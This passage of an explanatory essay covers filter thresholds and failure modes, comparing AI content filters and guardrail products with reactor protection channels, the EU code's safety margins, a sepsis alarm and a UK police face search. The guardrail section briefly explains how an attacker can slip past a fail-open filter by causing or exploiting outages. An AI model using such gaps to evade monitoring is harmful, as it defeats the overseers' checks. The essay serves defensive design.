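If a common cause makes both filters miss the same 0.5% of harmful requests, together they miss up to about 0.51%, and adding more filters that share this cause cannot bring the bound below 0.5%. A second filter helps much more if it comes from a different supplier and works on different evidence. Operators should test both filters on the same harmful requests before multiplying their miss rates.

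### What an operator can claim

To be defensible, a claim based on such tests must be specific. An operator might say that in September, version 4 of a filter, at a fixed threshold, missed 2 of 600 harmful English-language requests and blocked 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The operator would add that three reviewers collected the harmful requests without looking at the filter's verdicts, and that the miss rate on requests of that kind is below about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. Ray's recommended minimum for reporting includes much of this, such as both error rates at the setting in use and the population used for calibration. It also includes whether the agent can tell when the filter has blocked it.

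The operator can't conclude from 600 tests that harmful requests don't get through, or that the filter would withstand someone who spends a week trying to get past it. If the operator is mainly worried about careless or casual misuse, the tested rate may be enough to justify keeping the capability on behind a tighter filter. But if the main worry is a few skilled attackers, the most important number is how often they would succeed, and the tests don't measure that. Paying people to attack the filter will help find weaknesses, but a failed attempt is evidence only about similar attempts by similar people, and it becomes less informative as new methods of attack appear.

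The claim also holds only for a limited time. Eslamimehr treats a statistical guarantee as suspended once the traffic has shifted, which seems the right default because the number no longer describes anything in use. Any other change that puts a test out of date, such as a new model or a new tool, should also suspend the guarantee. Assembling a new set of several hundred labelled requests may take weeks, so the operator can list these events when the test is fresh and decide then whether the capability will be left running, restricted or switched off in the meantime.

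## Written rules for a safety check that cannot be trusted

US nuclear plants have rules for making this kind of decision in advance. A reactor's protection system contains groups of instruments that measure quantities such as pressure, water level and neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power output. A *channel* is one complete chain from a sensor to the switch at its end. When its reading reaches a set value, the *setpoint*, the channel trips, which counts as a vote to shut down the reactor. The setpoint corresponds to a filter's threshold, and when a test of it is late or goes badly, plant staff face the same question as an AI operator.

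The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, publishes model rules for the main reactor designs. The version for Westinghouse reactors, *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), binds a plant only through that plant's licence. Many of its numbers are in brackets because they vary between plants, and a plant with an approved program can replace some fixed time limits with risk-based ones.

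### A reactor channel that fails its test

Technicians test a channel by feeding it a simulated signal and noting the level at which it trips. They record this *as-found* value before adjusting anything, because it shows how the channel would have behaved since the last test. If the value is outside a predefined tolerance, they must verify that the channel is working properly before returning it to service. They must also reset the setpoint to within a tolerance around its nominal value, and declare the channel inoperable if they can't.

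These steps reflect TSTF-493, guidance from the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group. The NRC dates its fourth revision to May 2010. In an earlier revision, the TSTF based the judgement of whether a channel is operable on each plant's own method for calculating setpoints, including the instrument error it expects. A plant may choose a more cautious setpoint than the nominal one, but the channel is still tested, and the tolerances apply to the chosen setpoint.

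The specifications attach a time limit to each problem:

| Problem | What the plant must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One neutron-flux channel is inoperable | Put the channel in trip | 72 hours |
| Staff have not done so in time | Shut down the reactor | 6 more hours |
| No specific rule covers the fault | Shut down the reactor and cool it in stages | Start within 1 hour; shut down within 7, partly cooled within 13, cold within 37 |
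| Staff missed a scheduled test | Carry out the test | 24 hours or one test interval, whichever is longer |

The general shutdown rule would apply to two inoperable neutron-flux channels, for example, because the specific rule provides for only one.

A missed test has much milder consequences than a failed one. The plant gets extra time to run a missed test only if staff reasonably expect the channel to pass, and a delay of more than 24 hours requires a risk evaluation. For a test due every 184 days, the delay can last up to another 184 days. The specifications also let plants extend a test interval by a quarter, so a channel could in theory go more than 400 days without that test. If the channel then fails, or the extra time runs out, the plant must immediately treat the requirement as unmet.

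This leniency seems reasonable for an instrument with a long record of passing its tests, since a late test is not evidence of a fault. It would be harder to justify for an AI filter if the model or the traffic has changed since the last test, because the earlier results then give little reason to expect another pass.

The specifications are also stricter about starting up than about continuing to run. With limited exceptions, a plant can't enter an operating mode until staff have completed the tests for that mode on schedule. An AI developer following the same principle would require better evidence to launch a model than to keep one running for another week.

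### Two-out-of-four voting

Four channels measure neutron flux, and the reactor shuts down when any two of them trip. According to nostem's unofficial study notes for reactor operators, a channel in trip counts permanently as one of the two, so a trip in any of the other three is enough to shut the reactor down. If staff bypassed the channel instead, it would no longer count, and the reactor would shut down only when two of the other three tripped.

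Suppose each working channel has a probability *p* of missing a real emergency, independently of the others. With all four in service, the system misses the emergency if at least three channels miss it. With one in trip, all three of the others have to miss it. With one bypassed, two misses among the other three are enough. The probabilities are

$$P_{\text{2 of 4}} = 4p^3(1-p) + p^4$$

$$P_{\text{1 of 3}} = p^3$$

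$$P_{\text{2 of 3}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The same kind of counting gives the chance of a false shutdown. The table uses two invented figures, a 1% chance that a channel misses an emergency and a 1% chance that it trips falsely in a given quiet period.

| State of the doubtful channel | Votes needed for shutdown | Misses per million emergencies | False shutdowns per million quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
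| In service and working | 2 of 4 | about 4 | about 590 |
| In trip | 1 of the other 3 | 1 | about 29,700 |
| Bypassed | 2 of the other 3 | about 300 | about 300 |

Putting the channel in trip cuts misses to a quarter of their normal rate and raises false shutdowns about fiftyfold, so it is comparable to tightening a filter. Bypassing the channel raises misses about 75-fold. A channel that has failed silently and will never trip raises misses by the same amount, so there is good reason not to leave a doubtful channel as it is.

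Even so, the specifications let staff bypass the inoperable channel for up to 12 hours while they test the others. Testing a channel can make it trip, which would shut down the reactor if the inoperable channel were still in trip.

The high-flux channels need a further precaution because their detectors also help show whether power is evenly spread across the core. Besides putting the channel in trip, the plant can reduce power to 75% of its rated level or less within 78 hours. Or it can stay at higher power and, if the fault has left it unable to tell how power is spread, measure this independently every 12 hours with movable detectors inside the core.

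The voting example only partly applies to AI. Putting a reactor channel in trip takes the decision away from the doubtful instrument and gives it to three others that have passed their tests, but an operator who tightens the threshold of a single doubtful classifier still relies on that classifier's scores. The closest equivalent to putting the classifier in trip would be to treat every request as harmful, which amounts to disabling the capability.

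### What reactors have that filters lack

Plant staff can check a neutron-flux channel by calculating the reactor's power from its heat balance and comparing the result with the channel's reading. They typically do this once every 24 hours. If the calculated power is higher than the reading by more than 2% of rated power, they adjust the channel. The specifications require this correction only when the channel reads too low, which is the dangerous direction.

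The setpoint also has a physical basis. In a 2004 edition of its explanatory notes, the NRC distinguishes the *analytical limit* from a nominal setpoint placed some margin short of it. In the 2021 specifications, the nominal setpoint for high neutron flux is 109% of rated power, and the highest allowable value is 111.2%. Both figures are in brackets, and each plant has to replace them with its own.

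No instrument measures how harmful a request is, so an AI operator has to compare the classifier with people's judgements, which can differ. Instruments also drift for reasons unrelated to the setpoint, whereas attackers look for requests that score just below the threshold.

Redundancy is easier to copy, since an operator could run four classifiers and let them vote. But the benefit in the voting table depends on the classifiers failing independently, and classifiers with shared training data tend not to. Tightening the vote would also block more harmless requests. If each classifier independently blocked 5% of harmless requests, a two-of-four vote would block about 1.4% of them, and setting one classifier to always vote to block would raise that to about 14%. A reactor can run with one channel in trip because the other channels rarely trip falsely.

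Finally, a reactor has a known fallback state. In its notes for the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, the NRC explains that the reactor sustains a chain reaction only in its two highest operating modes, and that a reactor trip forces it into the mode below. A shut-down reactor still gives off heat and needs cooling, but engineers have worked out in advance what it requires. By contrast, disabling an AI service may leave its users in a situation that nobody has studied.

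AI operators can still copy part of the procedure. They can measure a filter's errors before retraining it, to find out what it let through while in use. They can also write down how long a doubtful filter may stay in use and what happens when that time runs out. They can do this without a physical reference, though the time limit would be harder to justify.

### The EU code's safety margins

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires a margin for error, but lets developers decide its size. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer should decide whether a model's *systemic risks*, the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, are acceptable. The chapter applies to the companies that provide those models, so it does not cover a hospital that runs a chatbot behind a filter.

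For each main risk, a company that signs the code defines measurable tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, so the tiers work much like capability thresholds. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.

The company then applies its test with a *safety margin*. It covers uncertainty about the whole assessment, unlike a filter's margin. The model may become more capable after the tests, testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities, or people may find ways around the safeguards. A developer that relies on a filter therefore has to allow for misses its own tests did not find.

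The code does not specify how large the margin must be. It lets companies estimate a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so the margin need not be a number. Two companies with the same evidence could choose different margins and reach opposite decisions, each with a written justification. An inspector can check a setpoint of 109% much more easily than a margin of this kind.

If a risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must also keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The measure doesn't specify which response fits which finding, and it has no deadline like the reactor's 72 hours. It is clearer that the burden of proof is on the company, which may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.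 A lack of evidence about a filter therefore counts against release.

The code's preamble endorses the precautionary principle but also encourages targeted methods that reduce a danger while preserving useful abilities, so the code doesn't favour switching a capability off whenever there is doubt. The preamble gives the example of limiting biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine, and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering and access for vetted users, provided they are robust enough against attack.

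Two reporting duties bear directly on unverified thresholds. In its report to the European AI Office, the company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These could include model changes and new tools that make a filter's test outdated. The company must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. A large difference would mean that the decision to release the model depends heavily on those safeguards working.

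The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to the European Commission (2025), providers can rely on the chapter to meet the Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. However, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *European AI Law Enters the Test of Practical Enforcement* (Arab 48, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

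On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, some of the requests concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market. Such requests come before formal proceedings and do not establish that a company broke the rules.

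### When the check returns no answer

A reactor operator can take hours to decide what to do with a doubtful channel, but guardrail software often has to handle a request within a second when its classifier has timed out or returned an error. The software's settings determine in advance how it does this, and the default settings differ between products.

Cisco's *Fail modes* describes DefenseClaw, a guardrail for AI agents, including coding agents such as Claude Code. It separates failures to reach the *gateway*, the program that checks each action, from unusable replies, such as one with no decision. By default, both kinds of failure let the action through with a warning. Cisco reasons that disabling a developer's tool because the gateway is restarting is worse than a brief gap in monitoring. An unusable reply is more likely to mean somebody has misconfigured the system, and blocking the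 action makes the problem impossible to ignore.

The *Fail Modes Guide*, from the GitHub account cdot65, describes a plugin with the opposite default. The plugin is for Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. When a scan fails, the plugin creates a substitute result with the verdict "block" and passes it to later checks, which then block sensitive tools. The plugin also rejects any configuration that combines failing closed with a mode in which the model decides whether to scan. If the model skipped a scan during an outage, no scan would fail, so the plugin would have no reason to block.

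Mend's *Error handling* describes a "fail-safe" default that lets the request continue when a guardrail breaks. This is nearly the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, which deny access in cases of doubt. An operator who chose a product by that label alone could easily get the wrong behaviour.

| Product | Failure | Default | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Gateway unreachable or returning a server error | Allow with a warning | Block |
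| Cisco DefenseClaw | Unusable reply | Allow, with a warning and a log entry | Block |
| cdot65's plugin | Failed scan | Block | Allow |
| Mend's guardrails | Error while a guardrail runs | Continue and record the failure | Raise an error, so that the application can block |

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed action before it runs and to block the action when review is unavailable. It also says that ambiguous or high-risk changes should wait for a person's approval. OpenAI runs its own safeguards on its cyber models, separate from the developer's review. It describes these safeguards as "still being calibrated", so they may sometimes flag legitimate work.

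Failing open leaves the system unguarded for as long as the fault lasts. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests while it is running but is unavailable 1% of the time, its overall catch rate is about 98%. Testing the filter while it is running wouldn't reveal this lower rate. The 98% figure also depends on harmful requests arriving at random. An attacker who notices an outage can concentrate requests in it, and one who can cause an outage, perhaps with an input too long to check in time, can bypass the filter at will.

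When a service fails closed, every outage of its filter becomes an outage of the service. Suppose a request has to pass five checks, each available 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent. At least one check would be down about 0.5% of the time, or roughly 44 hours a year. Adding filters to catch more harmful content therefore makes a service that fails closed less reliable, and after a few outages staff may be tempted to switch the checks off.

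In the earlier invented example, the service with no filter running would answer 999,990 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones a day, or about 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. It should fail closed if one harmful answer does more damage than 100,000 harmless answers are worth. The length of the outage doesn't affect this choice, because the harm and the lost answers both grow with it. An operator who thinks one harmful answer does as much damage as a million harmless answers are worth should therefore block even during a brief fault. The calculation changes if attackers arrive during the outage, which strengthens the case for blocking, or if users can cope without the service for an hour but not for a day.

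Cisco similarly advises leaving both settings open on a developer's laptop and closing both in regulated systems that serve several customers and can't skip any inspection. For other strict production systems, it recommends blocking actions after an unusable reply but allowing them when the gateway is unreachable. This avoids downtime when the gateway restarts, but an attacker can remove the check by taking the gateway offline.

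Whichever setting the operator chooses, the logs need to distinguish a failed check from a harmful request. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* describes a gateway that records when a guardrail failed and either let a request through (failing open) or blocked it (failing closed). Without that distinction, an outage could look like a wave of attacks, or the filter's measured false-positive rate could rise even though its threshold had not changed.

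The configuration file alone doesn't show what will happen. DefenseClaw still has an older setting for each type of agent, also named "fail_mode", whose default is "closed". Cisco warns that the scripts that check actions ignore this setting, so an operator could read "closed" in the file while the system fails open. API7's gateway likewise accepts a guardrail that isn't attached to any traffic and so inspects nothing. The surest way to find out is to disconnect the check on a test system and send a request that it should have blocked.

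## A sepsis alarm switched off and a police face search kept on

Reactor staff find a doubtful channel by testing it on a schedule. The two AI tools described here were already in daily use when doubts arose about them. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that a sepsis alarm was going off too often, and the hospital switched it off. In the UK, a laboratory's tests raised doubts about the face-recognition search that all the country's police forces share. The police made the search stricter, then undid the change within weeks.

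The sepsis alarm and the police face search each produce a score and act when it reaches a threshold, though neither is a chatbot safeguard. A false positive is an alert about a patient without sepsis, or a stranger's face offered as a possible match. A miss is a septic patient who sets off no alert, or a true match that the search does not return.

### How the sepsis alarm works

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death among US hospital patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis. Epic Systems includes one such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in its electronic records software.

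*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the model's first version as a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies inputs such as a patient's demographics, laboratory results and medication by weights, then converts the total into a likelihood of sepsis. "Penalized" means that training discourages large weights, so the model relies less on quirks in the training data. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold, and Epic's recommended range for that threshold includes 6.

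In 2021, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers published a validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that sepsis occurred in 7% of these hospital stays and that the model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had claimed. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. (MedCity News (2021) took the figure to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which is a different quantity.)

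For hospital inpatients at the standard thresholds, *External validation* cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, of 12%. At these rates, if about 70 patients in 1,000 hospital stays have sepsis, the alarm catches 23 of them and misses the other 47. It also goes off for about 170 patients who don't have sepsis. In total, roughly 190 patients have alerts, in line with the "nearly a fifth" that MedCity News reported.

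So the alarm was weak before COVID-19. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because a model with an AUC of 0.63 gives many septic and non-septic patients similar scores.

### The pandemic changes the patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. They applied a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so any change in the count came from the patients and their records.

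| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last row comes from the hospitals cancelling planned surgery, which removed many healthier patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to about 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43% in the first comparison, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The pattern was clearest in larger hospitals and more mixed in smaller ones.

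Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. They write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis and the alarm was producing spurious alerts, so the hospital's committee for governing clinical AI decided to deactivate it.

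One of the letter's authors chairs that committee, so this account comes from the people who made the decision. The evidence that the alerts were false is weaker than the evidence that there were many of them, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and sicker patients should set off more alerts, so some of the extra alerts may well have been correct.

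The hospital still had good reason to stop the alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources, and that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, a response that may not suit a patient with COVID-19. The patients on the wards no longer resembled those in the model's earlier tests, and a new validation would have required staff to establish which patients had sepsis while the hospital was filling up. Michigan acted on the complaints and the changed conditions instead of waiting for an error rate.

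Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals introducing a model in a new setting consider running it silently first, so that it scores patients but shows clinicians nothing. Running a model this way after a hospital switches off its alerts would also give a committee evidence for deciding when to switch them back on.

### What clinicians lost

A septic patient gains little from an alert if a doctor has already identified the sepsis, so the loss from switching the alarm off depends on how many patients it caught that clinicians had missed. MedCity News and Healthcare IT News both report a figure of 7% from the Michigan validation, but their wording doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all patients with sepsis or only of those whom clinicians missed. On the more generous reading, in every 1,000 hospital stays the alarm went off for about 190 patients and caught about 5 whom clinicians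 had missed. Wong told MedCity News that the model had "only minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

Later research at the same university suggests why the benefit was small. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before septic patients had received treatments or tests. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and starts medication, and those entries in the record can then raise the score. A model that depends on them mostly flags patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

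*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, however, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval, 9% to 29%). The studies looked at alert systems in general rather than Epic's model, and at emergency departments, where staff know less about a patient than they do on a ward. A hospital with a better alarm would lose more by switching it off. Michigan probably lost little by doing so in April 2020, though nobody measured the loss during the pause.

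Epic has since released a second version, which better distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* followed 227,091 inpatient stays in four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. It also found large differences between institutions, a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden. It recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and silence some alerts.

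*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* shows how much the new version's measured performance depends on whether the evaluator counts patients or predictions. When evaluated once per hospital stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged at a threshold of 25 had sepsis. When each prediction was evaluated separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the predictive value to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A model that scores a patient repeatedly can be right at least once during a stay and still interrupt nurses with many false alerts. Unless the software silences repeated alerts, the second set of figures is closer to what nurses experience. A hospital that chose its threshold from the first set could face complaints about alerts again, even without a pandemic.

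### How the police face search works

UK police use retrospective face recognition to identify someone after an event from an image, such as one taken by a doorbell camera or a phone. They submit the image to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. An algorithm from the company Cognitec scores how similar each stored face is to the submitted one and returns a list of the best candidates, leaving out any who score below the *match threshold*. Raising the threshold tightens the search, so officers see fewer candidates.

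The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the algorithm. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of nearly 180,000 custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. With no threshold, the correct face came first in all but three of the 3,513. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the database.

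For each threshold, the table gives the share of true matches returned, then the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one wrong face.

| Threshold | True matches returned | Wrong face returned: all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
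| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Press reports said that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row, where the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%. The lower rate probably rests on about one wrong match, so the true ratio could be very different, although the laboratory found the gap between white subjects and the other two groups too large to be due to chance. The ratio is also a poor guide to which threshold is safest. At 0.70 it is only about five, yet nearly three-quarters of the searches for absent Black women returned a wrong face. Tightening the search reduces wrong matches for everyone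 but makes the relative imbalance worse.

A wrong match usually endangers somebody in the database who looks like the person in the submitted picture and may become a suspect. Most of the candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory reweighted its results at a threshold of 0.70 to match police arrest numbers. White men made up about 69% of those arrests but only 29% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. The test database had equal numbers of people from each group, so the shares in actual use will differ.

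A high threshold also affects racial groups unequally. At 0.90 no search returned a wrong face, but the algorithm returned 98% of true matches for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. At 0.85 the laboratory considered the differences in false positives too small to test for significance, and the search still returned 97.4% of true matches.

These rates don't transfer directly to police work. The police database is about a hundred times as large, so many more wrong faces could pass the threshold. The test images were also generally sharp and well posed, and the laboratory did not calibrate the threshold for blurred pictures from shop cameras. It notes that image quality can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold.

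### A higher threshold, reversed within weeks

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. It reports that the NPCC ordered the threshold raised to a level that significantly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers a later official inspection, reports that the NPCC told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting again later that month.

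The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500. The NPCC documents say that the higher threshold reduced the impact of bias across race, age and sex, but also that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

Whether the police lost anything valuable depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. Suppose the higher setting worked as well on real images as 0.90 did in the laboratory, returning about 92% of true matches and no wrong ones. Then the 14 searches in every 100 that still returned a match would all have found the right person, and only about 15 of the 100 people sought would have been in the database. At the old setting, about 41 of the 56 searches with a match would have returned only wrong matches.

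The change could instead have hidden 42 good leads in every 100 searches. This would be the case if all 56 searches that returned a match at the lower threshold had included the right person, but poor images reduced the scores of true matches so much that only a quarter passed the higher one. A fall from 56% to 14% is consistent with both cases. The police could have found out which was closer to the truth by fully investigating a few hundred searches that returned a match only at the lower threshold. They could also have tried a threshold between the two.

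The forces' complaint was therefore weak evidence for returning to the lower threshold, because a lower threshold will always produce more leads, whether or not they are any good. Biometric Update reports that His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police, has since found that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the technology. If they couldn't show what it contributed at the lower threshold, they can't have known how much they lost by raising it.

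### Relying on people to catch the errors

The official defence of the lower threshold is that people check the results. The Home Office says a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine a potential match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. In guardrail terms, the human check is a second filter, so more false positives from the face search are acceptable. That is reasonable if the second filter works, but its error rate needs evidence too. The check is also vulnerable because the algorithm selects strangers who resemble the person in the picture, so the wrong faces that reach an officer are the ones most likely to fool a person as well.

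The 2026 inspection tested this defence. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a few cases in which officers had trusted the software too much and acted inappropriately as a result. The Home Office had said police reissued their training and guidance in response to the bias, but in its own survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

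Audits might have caught such mistakes, but few forces carried them out properly. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. According to NPCC figures reported by LBC, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

The extent of the resulting harm is unclear. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any. The lack of reported cases is only modestly reassuring because there were so few complete audits, and a count of arrests leaves out people whom the police questioned and released.

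The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Home Office and the NPCC also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's summary puts the rate of true matches at the police setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, since only those thresholds reach that rate in the laboratory's results. At 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong face.

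The lasting remedy is a better algorithm, but it has been slow to arrive. The police run version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.9 is current and that Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, though that claim would need its own test. The Home Office chose a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office says independent testing found settings at which the new algorithm shows no significant demographic variation. In December 2025 it expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. By late 2026, as Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports, it planned to make the algorithm available to forces in 2027. A stricter threshold would have been a stopgap for more than two years, which makes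 the forces' objection easier to understand, but the people in the database have carried the risk of the looser threshold for just as long.

### Why the two operators chose differently

Both operators gave their own staff what they asked for. Switching off the alarm spared Michigan's nurses the false alerts, and lowering the face-search threshold brought back the leads that police officers wanted. The staff complained about problems they could see, while the errors on the other side were nearly invisible. A patient whose sepsis the alarm might have caught earlier would never know it, and a woman whose custody photograph appeared in a list of candidates wouldn't know unless an officer contacted her.

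The earlier invented example assumed that users complain about false positives and don't notice misses. That holds for a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, and it held for the nurses. The opposite happens in the face search, where officers notice an empty result but a wrong match looks to them like a lead. An operator who waits for complaints will therefore correct whichever error its users notice, moving the threshold in the direction they prefer. If the other error doesn't harm those users, somebody has to measure it deliberately.

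Michigan's hospital managed without its sepsis alarm. Its doctors and nurses had always diagnosed sepsis themselves, and the evidence suggests that the alarm added little to what they already knew. The police could also have worked without face search, since they had other ways to identify suspects, such as publishing pictures in the media. HMICFRS does regard the search as a valuable tool that is much faster than comparing images by hand. But nobody had proposed removing it, and one search in seven still returned a match at the higher threshold, which the police abandoned after a few weeks.

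The two operators also differed in how much they stood to lose by being wrong. If the hospital's committee was mistaken, it lost an alarm of doubtful value and could switch it back on. If the NPCC was mistaken in keeping the higher threshold, some offenders might have gone unidentified, and a police chief would have to answer for that. If it was mistaken in lowering the threshold, the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. The NPCC represents the forces that use the search, so it was badly placed to weigh the leads they would gain against the risk to others. Michigan's committee was no more independent of the hospital, but nothing suggests that the hospital's staff wanted the alerts to continue.

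Police forces can switch a face-recognition system off. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that Essex Police paused its live system, which scans passers-by, after a study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to target Black people. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused the system before the regulator's audit. Essex paused only its own cameras, whereas the national threshold applied to every force at once, and any of them could object.

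The government now plans a law that would take part of this choice away from the police. Forces would have to show independent evidence that a system does not discriminate by age, sex or race, and a new oversight body could pause deployments. That body will need to see the threshold in use and the error rates measured at it, and the police have so far published neither.

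## ChatGPT's age predictor and the delayed adult mode

OpenAI's age predictor scores ChatGPT accounts, much as the sepsis alarm scores patients and the police search scores faces. It estimates from the way people use their accounts whether they are likely to be under 18, and ChatGPT applies stricter rules to accounts that seem to belong to minors. OpenAI also planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversation, and the predictor would have helped keep minors out of it. The company has since put that plan on hold.

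### How the predictor works

OpenAI announced the age predictor in September 2025 and began introducing it in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when it is usually active, how its use changes over time and what age the user has stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists the general topics the user talks about. Minors who state their true age get the restrictions automatically, so the predictor matters mainly for those who claim to be adults. Its prediction can override a stated date of birth and can change as the account's activity changes. Neither document gives an error rate or the threshold at which the system treats an account as a minor's.

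OpenAI has called the restricted mode ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. It reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it limits sexual, romantic or violent role play. It runs inside the ordinary app, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can add further controls.

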